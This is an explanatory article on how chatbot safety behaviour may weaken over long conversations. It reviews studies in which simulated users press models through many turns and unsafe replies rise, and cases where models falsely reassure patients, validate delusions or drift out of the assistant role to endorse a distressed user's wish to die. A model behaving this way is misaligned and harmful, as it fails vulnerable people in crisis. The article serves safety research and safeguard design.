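# Model degradation clocks and user exposure clocks in chatbot safeguards

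## What is the difference between a model degradation clock and a user exposure clock?

Developers train chatbots to respond safely when a user is in danger, for example, by withholding instructions for self-harm and pointing the person to a crisis line. With heavy use, the chatbot's replies may become less safe as a conversation gets longer, and many hours with a chatbot may harm a person even if every reply is sound. Both concerns appear in *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published on 26 August 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI the same day.

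OpenAI wrote that the model's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that breaks the safeguards. The only line about the person, in a list of existing protections, is that ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. OpenAI had launched these break reminders three weeks earlier. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the pop-up, which reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?", under the heading "Keeping you in control of your time".

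If a second person took over a chat at message 300, the model would continue from the same 300 messages, and any weakening of its safety behaviour would remain, even though the new user had only just started chatting. If the original user opened a new chat instead, the model would start afresh, but the user would already have spent the evening chatting.

A *model degradation clock* counts tokens, turns or messages in the current conversation as a proxy for how far the model's safety behaviour may have weakened. A *user exposure clock* measures how long or how often a person has used a chatbot, in minutes, hours or days, and can run across conversations. Both names are descriptive labels. OpenAI writes of "long interactions" and "long sessions", and legislators who require periodic notices to users write of hours of continuing interaction. Such ordinary wording easily blurs the distinction.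 OpenAI's hotline example, for instance, involves both many messages and a long period of time, so it is unclear which matters.

### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model processes text in *tokens*, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token is about three-quarters of an English word, but the ratio varies with the model and the language. A limit of 50,000 tokens therefore allows a longer conversation in some languages than in others.

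A *turn* is one message by either side, so "Hello, Claude" and the reply "Hello!" are two turns, which together form an exchange. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the chess convention, in which a user's query and the reply make one turn and each message is a "ply". A rule that took effect after 20 turns would let a conversation run twice as long under that convention.

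The *context* is everything the model receives when it writes a reply, which is more than the chat visible on the screen. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the technical documentation for the Claude models, lists the developer's instructions, every earlier message, images, attached documents and the results of any tools the model has used. The product sends all of it with every request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives a small example. The first request contains the greeting "Hello, Claude" and is 12 tokens long, and the reply is 6. When the user then asks for a description of language models, the program sends the greeting, the reply and the new question together, 30 tokens in all, and the model answers with 309. A third request would contain roughly 340 tokens before adding the user's next message.

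Some interfaces can now store the conversation so the developer doesn't have to resend it. This changes only where the conversation is kept. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in a stored conversation as input to each new request.

The model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output, do not change during a chat. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, describes a model as a "stateless function" that takes in text, returns a continuation and remains the same afterwards. He cites Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, who explained that tens of thousands of servers load the same model file, which never changes. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, praise or correction during a chat does not affect the weights either. That article also describes exceptions in research, such as Google's Titans design, in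 which a small added module updates its own weights during use. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, treats learning from deployment as still to come.

"Degradation" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because the model does not wear out. While it gives a poor answer to message 400 in one conversation, the same model file is answering someone else's first message with its safety behaviour intact. OpenAI described a difference in behaviour between short and long contexts.

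Lampinen and his colleagues at Google DeepMind found a direction in the internal activity of Gemma 3, an openly available Google model, that separates true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then gave the model conversations in which a chatbot drifts into odd claims, such as that it is conscious or a god. By the end, true and false answers had switched sides along that direction for questions on the conversation's topic, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. The researchers had replayed scripts from other sources as though Gemma had written them, and a conversation they held with Gemma itself gave similar results. The text in the context was therefore enough to produce the change, without any history of use. However, the experiment concerns internal representations in role-play, so it is weak evidence about how often a model fails a user in crisis.

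*Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) measures how much earlier text matters in ordinary chats. One model answered the last user message in each of 180 English conversations, once with all the earlier turns and once with none. A second model judged whether the two answers differed in a way that could change what the user does, for instance by giving a different recommendation or refusing. They did in 44.7% of cases after weighting (95% interval 33.8% to 56.1%). The model gave only one answer per condition, so some of that figure may reflect ordinary variation between runs of the same prompt. The study also excluded conversations about self-harm and those longer than about 12,000 tokens. The earlier turns mostly improved the answers, raising the average score by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 4. A longer context therefore changes how a model behaves, but whether it makes safety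 behaviour worse has to be tested separately.

### What a new conversation removes

A new conversation usually removes any weakening caused by the old context, since the model's weights do not change. Willison recommends starting a fresh chat when a model begins making obvious mistakes or refuses a valid question for some odd reason. But a new chat does not reset the user's accumulated hours. Someone who presses "new chat" after chatting for three hours has a conversation with zero messages but has still been chatting for three hours.

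A *session* is a stretch of continuous use by one person. It can include several conversations, such as three chats opened in a row without a pause. A single conversation can also span several sessions if, for example, someone starts planning a holiday in a chat on Monday evening and returns to it on Tuesday.

Even within one conversation, the context does not grow for ever. The *context window* is the most tokens a model can take at once. Anthropic's help pages equate a window of 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, and many of its current models have windows of a million. Near the limit, many products use *compaction*, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. Six weeks of messages about a house move might shrink to a page with the dates, the budget and the name of the removal firm. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* describes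 this for paying users who have code execution switched on, and says it lets most conversations continue indefinitely. When compaction happens depends on the product as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a window of 500,000 tokens in the chat product, a million in the programming tool Claude Code and 200,000 in Cowork, another Anthropic product.

Compaction complicates any model degradation clock because it reduces the number of tokens in the context without any action by the user, while the number of messages exchanged keeps rising. A summary also may not give the model a clean start. Tannenbaum had his model answer a third time, with the earlier turns replaced by a summary of at most 160 words. The average quality of the answers was almost the same as with the full conversation, but 30.8% differed materially from the full-conversation answers (subject to the same doubt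 about chance variation). A compacted conversation is best treated as a third condition, distinct from both the full context and an empty one.

*Persistent memory*, information about a user that a product carries from one conversation into later ones, also blurs the boundary. If a person mentions being vegetarian in March, the chatbot can take that into account in a new chat about dinner in April. Willison explains that the early version in ChatGPT simply recorded short notes and silently added them to the context of later chats. Since 10 April 2025, the feature has drawn on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. With memory on, a new chat starts short, but earlier conversations can still influence it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a temporary chat with an "Unpersonalized" setting, which is about as close as a ChatGPT user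 can get to starting without that influence.

Starting a new chat removes a possible cause of unsafe replies, but it also removes some of the evidence that the user needs help. The August 2025 post gives the example of someone who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another, which would lack that warning. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) adds that a message may look harmless alone while the pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something more concerning. OpenAI now allows limited safety-relevant context in rare, high-risk situations even when the user has turned memory off, and it reports safer replies in its own tests of short "safety summaries".

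### The four parts of a trigger

A clock only counts. To protect anyone it has to be part of a *trigger*, a rule that sets off a safeguard, and every trigger has four parts:

- a unit, such as tokens or minutes;
- a threshold, the number at which the rule takes effect;
- a reset condition, which returns the count to zero or lowers it;
- a response, which is what then happens.

Compaction has all the parts of a clock, although its purpose is to save space. In the developer version, described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, the unit is input tokens, the developer sets the threshold, and the response is a summary of the conversation. The summary also resets the clock, because the shorter text lowers the token count. The parts of ChatGPT's break reminder are harder to identify. The response is public, and the phrase "long sessions" suggests that the unit is time. But OpenAI's announcement gave no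 threshold or reset condition, only a promise to keep tuning when and how the reminders appear.

The reset condition is the easiest part to overlook, but it can determine whether a rule has any effect, even when the unit, threshold and response stay the same. For example, a user might have six 50-minute chats in a day, with a break reminder set to appear after 60 minutes of use. If the count restarts with every new chat, the reminder never appears in those five hours, but if it restarts only at midnight, the reminder appears ten minutes into the second chat.

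Responses also differ in whether they are meant for the user or the model. A break reminder is for the user, as is an AI-status notice, which is a notice that the chatbot is not human. An instruction reminder restates the model's instructions in the context, and the user may never see it. Anthropic's interface lets developers insert this kind of message partway through a conversation.

| | Model degradation clock | User exposure clock |
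|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Tokens, turns or messages in the current conversation | Minutes, hours or days of use, across conversations if the rule provides for it |
| What resets it | A new conversation; compaction, in part | A long enough break, or the end of a set period such as a day; a new conversation does not |
| Whose state it stands for | The model's, in this conversation | The person's |
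| Which harm it tracks | Unsafe replies | Emotional reliance and other possible effects of long use |

*Emotional reliance* means attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI treats it as a separate safety area, alongside self-harm and conditions such as psychosis or mania.

Both clocks are indirect measures of risk. A conversation of 80,000 tokens may be safe, and a person may spend four hours working on a tax return with a chatbot without coming to harm. The clocks are attractive because software can easily count tokens and time without judging what the user is saying or feeling.

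Keeping two counts at once is also not unusual for a chatbot company. Anthropic already distinguishes length limits, which apply to a single conversation, from usage limits, which apply to all of a user's conversations over a period. A user who hits a usage limit can wait for it to reset or pay for more. Anthropic set both limits to ration capacity and did not choose their thresholds for safety.

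## Does a model's safety behaviour weaken as a conversation grows?

OpenAI warned in August 2025 that safeguards can weaken in long exchanges, but it published no measurements. Researchers have since tested the claim, with mixed results. When a simulated user keeps pressing for something harmful, models give unsafe replies far more often later in the conversation than at the start. When the user is vulnerable but isn't trying to get round the safeguards, some models get worse as the conversation grows and others become more careful. Adding length without pressure from a user has made some models refuse harmful tasks less often and others more often.

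### Persistent pressure over 51 replies

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and Gemma-4-26B from Google. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing that request. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. The *safe-response rate* is the share of a model's replies at a given point in the conversation that were labelled safe.

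Salmani and Lewis call a message's position in the conversation its "depth". The opening request is at depth 0, the model's replies have odd depths, and the simulated user's later messages have even ones. Depth 11 is therefore the model's sixth reply, and depth 101 its fifty-first.

For the short conversations, they built ten complete trees for each model and request. In each tree, the model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and so on until there were 2,048 replies at depth 11. A complete tree to depth 101 would be impossibly large, so for the long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths per model and request.

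| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe-response rate drops by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, but by only 16 to 23 more over the next 45 replies. Salmani and Lewis report that the decline begins around depth 3 or 4, roughly the model's second reply. Under this kind of pressure, a safeguard that first acted at message 100 would come after most of the decline.

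The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, whereas research on attacks usually ends them there. The rates at the fifty-first reply therefore include many conversations in which the model had already given an unsafe reply much earlier. They do not show how likely a model is to reply unsafely after refusing fifty times.

More openly harmful requests from the simulated user can't account for the whole decline in the safety of the model's replies. Salmani and Lewis also ran Llama Guard on the user's messages, which generally became safer over time, especially after depths 30 to 40, while the model's replies kept getting worse. But they point out that a message a classifier rates as harmless can still pursue the original aim.

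The experiment shows that safety behaviour can decline, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It covers two requests and relies on one automatic judge, which may mark a late reply as unsafe partly because of the conversation before it. The 2,048 replies at the end of each tree descend from two opening replies, so they are far from independent. Few people will pursue the same forbidden request through fifty exchanges.

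### Virtual patients who want reassurance

A chatbot can also fail by being too comforting. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), Cheng, Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 play 50 virtual patients in conversations of up to 20 rounds with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3. They also used GPT-5.2 to judge whether each reply crossed a boundary, for example by promising that nothing would go wrong, acting as a therapist or approving of self-harm. In one version the emotional pressure rose along a preset path, and in the other the patient adapted to the chatbot's previous reply.

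The models crossed a boundary in 87.3% of the preset conversations and 88% of the adaptive ones. In the preset conversations, the rate was 98% for DeepSeek-Chat, 86% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 78% for Grok-3. Cheng and colleagues give a total of 150 tests, but these percentages imply 150 in each version, or 50 per model. About half of the breaches involved unjustified certainty, such as telling a patient "You will definitely be fine", while approval of self-harm was much rarer.

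The two versions differed mainly in timing. The first breach came at round 9.21 on average with preset pressure and at round 4.64 with adaptive pressure. All three models failed earlier when the patient adapted, and DeepSeek-Chat's average fell from round 9.14 to round 3.64.

Each conversation ended at the first breach, so the study measures how long a boundary lasted, not whether replies kept getting worse. A high breach rate can occur without any weakening. If every reply carried the same 10% risk of a breach, 88% of 20-round conversations would contain one, on average at about round 7. The actual breaches came later than that when the pressure built slowly and earlier when the patient pushed hard from the start, so their timing seems to depend more on the pressure than on the number of rounds. A threshold of eight rounds would come just before the average breach for patients who built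 pressure slowly and well after it for those who pushed hard immediately.

The same arithmetic complicates the results of *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tested ten character-playing models in dialogues of one, three, five and seven turns. For eight of the ten, the share of unsafe dialogues rose with each increase in length. But a seven-turn dialogue gives a model seven chances to fail, so this share can rise even if the risk per reply stays constant. Among the seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe, about 16% did so at the first reply, 40% at the second or third and 44% later. A single-turn test would have missed most of these failures, but that alone does not show that later replies were riskier.

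Rates per reply avoid this problem. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model played the user and continued conversations from a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour. In conversations where the model's first reply met the requirement being tested, 25.6% of replies violated it at turn 2 and 31.5% at turn 4. The risk per reply did increase, but only modestly and over a very short stretch of conversation.

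*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese-language test of medical safety, shows a much faster drop. The median safety score fell from about 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third. The conversation is still too short at that point to fill the model's context window, and a threshold of tens of thousands of tokens would miss this kind of failure.

### Separating length from pressure

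In tests with a persistent user, at least four things grow together: the length of the context, the repetition of the request, the pressure from the user and the number of concessions the model has already made. Salmani and Lewis say they do not isolate length and describe their result as a decline under sustained persistence. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a project on training models that handle both images and text, attributes the drop in its multi-turn tests to longer dialogue and stronger attacks combined. To isolate length, researchers have to add text while keeping the request the same.

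In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as web search. They added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to harmful and harmless tasks from an existing benchmark, AgentHarm. The filler was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks, none of which pressured the model to comply.

With random tokens as filler, the four models behaved quite differently:

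- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks with no filler and about 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the filler grew. The paper's abstract puts the final rate at about 10%, while the main text says it was half the starting rate.
- GPT-5 refused at a very high rate throughout.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens, then more often near the limit of its context window.

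Length alone can therefore change how often a model refuses, but the direction varies by model. A higher refusal rate also doesn't clearly make a model safer. GPT-4.1-nano refused more, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it may not be more dangerous in practice.

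These results are also weak evidence about ordinary chats, which do not consist of random tokens. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) uses a more realistic design, with a factual yes/no question at the end of conversations of up to 21 turns. The effects again differed between the three models, but the experiment measured accuracy, not safety.

Another method could help separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of the model's earlier concessions. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies with neutral text of the same length and compares the final answers. Applying this to Salmani and Lewis's conversations would preserve their length and the user's persistence but remove the model's earlier concessions. If the safe-response rate then recovered, it would be better to count concessions than messages.

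### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's results look much better than those from the persistent-user tests. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a new set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, based on real situations and chosen because the model was likely to fail. OpenAI estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in these conversations. It also says the October version of GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor and its safety held up better over long conversations.

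This doesn't contradict Salmani and Lewis, who tested different models with a different judge and a much more persistent user. It also doesn't establish that the decline has gone, because OpenAI doesn't say how long the conversations were or what share of replies would have been safe at the start of the same conversations. The same model scored 91% on a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations. Its higher score in long conversations more likely reflects the choice of test cases than a benefit of length. OpenAI warns that error rates on such selected cases do not represent ordinary traffic.

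In May 2026 OpenAI reported that new training and other safety updates had further improved safe-response performance in long single conversations, by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). These are probably relative gains, though OpenAI does not say so. A relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and at 60%, two in five replies would still fall short of the intended response.

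The May tests checked whether the model recognised that earlier messages had changed the meaning of a later request, such as an ordinary-looking question from someone who had previously hinted at suicide. This is narrower than testing resistance to a long conversation. A model can get better at recognising such changes by making more use of earlier messages, but this may not help it withstand repeated pressure.

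Outside researchers would need the absolute rates at several stated conversation lengths, and the conversations or something close to them, to judge either result. OpenAI published none of these with the May figures. The October post gives an absolute score, but it states no lengths in its text and includes no test material for replicating the result.

### Vulnerable users who are not testing the safeguards

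Several recent studies use conversations in which the user becomes deluded or distressed but doesn't try to defeat the chatbot's safety training, because people in crisis usually don't.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested five models using a character called "Lee", a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. A researcher first played Lee in a 116-turn chat with an earlier version of GPT-5. The team then sent each model 12 test messages with no earlier chat, after the first 50 turns and after all 116 turns (about 30,000 tokens), presenting the chatbot's earlier replies as the model's own. Human raters scored the new answers from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion as true, and for protective behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

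GPT-4o became much less safe as the conversation grew. Its average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with part of the chat and 2.12 with all of it, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 for risk without any history, which left less room for it to worsen, and its increase narrowly missed statistical significance. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as they were given more of the same chat.

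Nicholls and colleagues used a single transcript and, with few exceptions, one answer per combination. Their raters could see how much history each answer followed. The transcript also became more extreme, and by the end the chatbot was claiming to be conscious and Lee believed he could edit reality. The result therefore reflects both the length of the conversation and its content. The better models may have become more careful partly because they had more signs of illness to respond to.

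Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, found a similar split. They sent the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, to 15 models. In the messages, a user moves from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem on day 3, GPT-5.1 Thinking on day 14 and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did.

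Most of the models became more cautious later in the conversation, but the messages had also become more alarming. Models that recognised a problem did not always protect the user. GPT-5.1 Instant, for example, settled on a clinical view of the situation by day 21 but never suggested that the user step away from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues ran only one conversation per model, so small differences between models mean little.

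Earlier caution may also help sustain later caution. In a review of individual cases, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a model that, once it had offered help, kept doing so with growing urgency as the user's delusion deepened. What the user says can matter as much as how long the conversation has run. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares matched conversations in which distress rises, with and without delusional beliefs. In the most dangerous phase, two smaller open models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B, intervened far less often in the delusional version. These models could therefore behave very differently at the same turn number.

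### Do recent models still decline?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to real use. The researchers took stretches of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots, and asked current models to write a new reply to each user message. GPT-5.1 judged whether the replies showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. To test the effect of length, the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversation and left the message under test unchanged.

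With 350 more messages in the conversation, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. These figures appear to be for GPT-5.4, because it was the model used in the study's length tests and it failed in exactly 30.0% of cases with the shorter history. The increase averages about three percentage points per 100 messages, far slower than the collapse under persistent pressure.

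Moore and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of conversation length from that of the chatbot's earlier behaviour. Their regression held constant the share of the chatbot's previous replies that already showed the behaviour being measured. Another 100 messages then raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and relationship behaviour, such as declaring affection, by about six. Discouragement of harm fell by about four points. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on actively facilitating harm.

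This is better evidence than the persistent-attacker tests that accumulated conversation has an effect. It suggests that the model's earlier replies are not the whole explanation. But the added messages also contain the user's history of distress and delusion, which the regression doesn't control for, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length.

The self-harm comparison also uses two different sets of stretches, because the 30.0% covers all the selected stretches and the 41.1% can only cover those with at least 350 earlier messages. If people in very long conversations are harder to help, some of the increase comes from comparing different cases. Moore and colleagues repeated the test on a constant set of stretches for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but they report no such check for self-harm. The self-harm measure is also based on 40 stretches from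 only six people.

GPT-5.4's decline was mostly a loss of protective behaviour. It never facilitated self-harm in the standard test, which used the shorter history. With 350 extra messages, it still discouraged self-harm in about 59% of cases, compared with 30% for GPT-4o without the extra messages. The difference between the two models is larger than the measured effect of several hundred messages, so a message limit that suits one could be far too strict or too loose for the other.

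These tests may understate the problem in real products. Moore and colleagues, like Nicholls and colleagues, tested the models through a developer interface (API) rather than a chat app with its own instructions and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that researchers almost never test the apps themselves. When Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the logged messages again, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of cases, compared with 86.2% in the original logs. They expected a gap because they had selected harmful conversations, but they suggest that memory and other features of the app may also have contributed.

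At least one fairly recent model, GPT-5.4, still becomes less protective as a real user's conversation grows. The tested version dates from March 2026, and by May OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the shorter histories, but they varied the length only for GPT-5.4, so their results don't show whether other companies' models, or OpenAI's later ones, decline in the same way.

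## What causes the weakening, and does it follow tokens, turns or content?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why safety behaviour weakens during a conversation. Which unit to use depends on the cause, since a token count is useful only if the weakening grows with the number of tokens. Some proposed causes may work that way, but others depend on what the user and the model have written, and can take effect within a few messages or never.

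Most experiments on what causes the weakening used maths problems, code or formatting rules, where a program can check the answer. They did not measure safety, so applying their results to a user in crisis involves some guesswork.

### Instructions receive a smaller share of attention

When a language model writes a token, it draws on all the earlier tokens in the context but gives them different weights. These *attention* weights add up to 1, so any weight given to new text leaves less for older text. The developer's instructions usually come first, in the system prompt. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would get 20% of it in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2% in a context of 10,000. After a long chat, the instructions would still be in the context but would have less influence on the reply.

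Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. In each of 200 conversations, two copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French. At each round, the researchers swapped the user's message for a test question, and a short program checked whether the answer followed the instruction. Over the eight rounds, the model gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow the other copy's.

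Li and colleagues' attention measurements don't fit the simple account, though. In a smaller Llama 2 model, they tracked one attention head, one of many attention calculations a model runs in parallel. The system prompt's share of that head's attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the chatbot's own text stays close to what is already in the context and the user's messages bring in unrelated material. On this explanation, the loss follows turns, or the amount of user text, more than total tokens. They claim only that drift and falling attention occur together, although artificially raising attention to the system prompt did make the model follow it better.

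A larger test initially appears to support tokens as the cause. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models on eight formatting rules during a simulated software-debugging session. Some rules required an element, such as an incident number in every reply, and others prohibited one, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it never left out the incident number. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. Many safety rules are also prohibitions, but no one has tested whether compliance with them falls at a similar rate.

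To separate the effects of tokens and turns, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, to some conversations. Across roughly 4,000 trials, failures rose with the number of tokens, while the number of turns made no measurable difference. But much of the variation in tokens came from the tool descriptions. When Gamage tested two models with slightly longer, neutral descriptions instead, these reproduced at most 38% of the effect, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length.

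Falling attention might also weaken the influence of text in the context, such as a company's written safety rules or something the user disclosed an hour ago. But it can't directly explain the loss of trained behaviour, because a model that learned during training to suggest a crisis line has no sentence in the context that could lose attention.

### The model builds on its own earlier replies

Each reply becomes part of the context for the next one. If a model has already answered two borderline questions, it may be more likely to answer a third, because language models are good at continuing patterns. Salmani and Lewis suggest this as one reason for the decline they found, though their experiment didn't isolate it.

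*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* comes closer to doing so, though with ordinary tasks such as maths and database queries. In 264 conversations, the researchers replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply, the gain was 0.068. The improvement therefore came from removing what the model had said, with no measurable effect from shortening the conversation.

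The effect varied a lot by task and model. The average gain over the full set of 2,973 conversations was only 0.027. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier replies. This makes sense if those replies sometimes contain useful work. In a conversation about self-harm, they might contain a concession, but also a warning that helps keep later replies careful.

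The researchers also took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. They tried about six replacements per conversation, and repeat runs did not always agree, so some of the improvements were probably luck. More than half of the replacements changed nothing, and a reply's distance from the end was almost unrelated to its effect. The harm seems to come from particular replies, which can't be found by counting turns or by looking only at recent replies.

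Two other studies suggest the same. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that errors and quirks of style spread from one reply to the next in real conversations. Keeping only the latest exchange, or one-sentence summaries of the model's replies, often gave equally good answers with about an eighth of the text. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue in which researchers had checked the earlier replies for mistakes, performance stayed largely stable as turns increased. Extra turns may do little damage when the model's earlier replies are sound.

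A model's earlier replies don't fully explain the weakening, because Moore and colleagues controlled for them and still found that conversation length made some behaviours worse. A model can also avoid continuing a bad pattern, as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did in tests by Nicholls and colleagues.

The best measure for this cause is the number of concessions the model has made, or perhaps their seriousness. To count them, a product needs a classifier that detects concessions in each reply, which is much harder than counting tokens.

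### Emotional and philosophical talk moves the model out of character

A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, so it can imitate many characters. Later training gets it to respond as one of them, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) argue that this training ties the model only loosely to the assistant character, and that some conversations pull it towards other characters.

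They had three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role they averaged the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. They subtracted the average across the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant. The difference is a direction in the model's activations, and a reply's position along it shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

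When Lu and colleagues pushed the models' activations towards the assistant end of the direction, the models gave fewer harmful answers to requests that told them to play a villain. Pushing the other way made the models more likely to claim to be someone else, with a birthplace and years of work experience.

The researchers then measured each model's position over conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The models stayed within their usual range when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI is conscious. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user.

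Drifting away from the assistant end makes harmful replies more likely but not certain. In another test, the researchers gave a model a role and then asked it a harmful question. The further the role was from the assistant end, the more often the answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end. Distance was not the only factor, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. In one long simulated conversation, Llama drifted until it claimed a special bond with a distressed user and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

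Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest user message and not on where the model was before, which suggests that this drift doesn't simply build up with length. The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. These results are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it. The analysis covered messages from all four kinds of conversation, so the strong prediction may partly reflect the difference between a message about code and a message about grief.

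Better evidence comes from a conversation in which the drift reversed and the model became safer as the text grew longer. At the start, a user told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. After a run of practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, its activations returned to the assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, whereas before it had complied consistently.

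With this cause, the weakening follows the kind of content. A coding conversation may run for hours without much drift, while one about loneliness can drift within 15 turns. These results come from simulated users and from models that were not the most advanced available, so the same measurements on current commercial models might differ.

### Safety training used mostly short examples

In much safety training, people or other models rate a single reply to a single prompt. A model trained this way may learn to recognise a dangerous request on its own but miss the same request after 200 messages about something else. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues blame instruction drift on this mismatch between training and use. Salmani and Lewis start from the same premise.

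Neither pair of experiments tested this explanation. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same safety material, one with short exchanges and the other with long conversations, and then compare them at several conversation lengths. OpenAI's report of safer replies in long conversations after new training is consistent with the explanation, but the company made other safety updates too.

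Short training examples would explain why a model gives in to the pressures already described, rather than add another pressure that builds up during the chat. They therefore don't imply a separate unit for measuring the weakening. It would start when a conversation became longer or stranger than the ones the model was trained on, and that point could shift with each new model.

### Earlier warnings disappear from the context

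When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the product has to cut off the oldest messages (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). Suppose a user mentions early in a conversation that they have thought about taking an overdose, and weeks later asks in the same conversation about the maximum dose of a painkiller. The question is alarming if the disclosure is still in the context, but if the summary has left it out, the question looks routine and the model may answer it.

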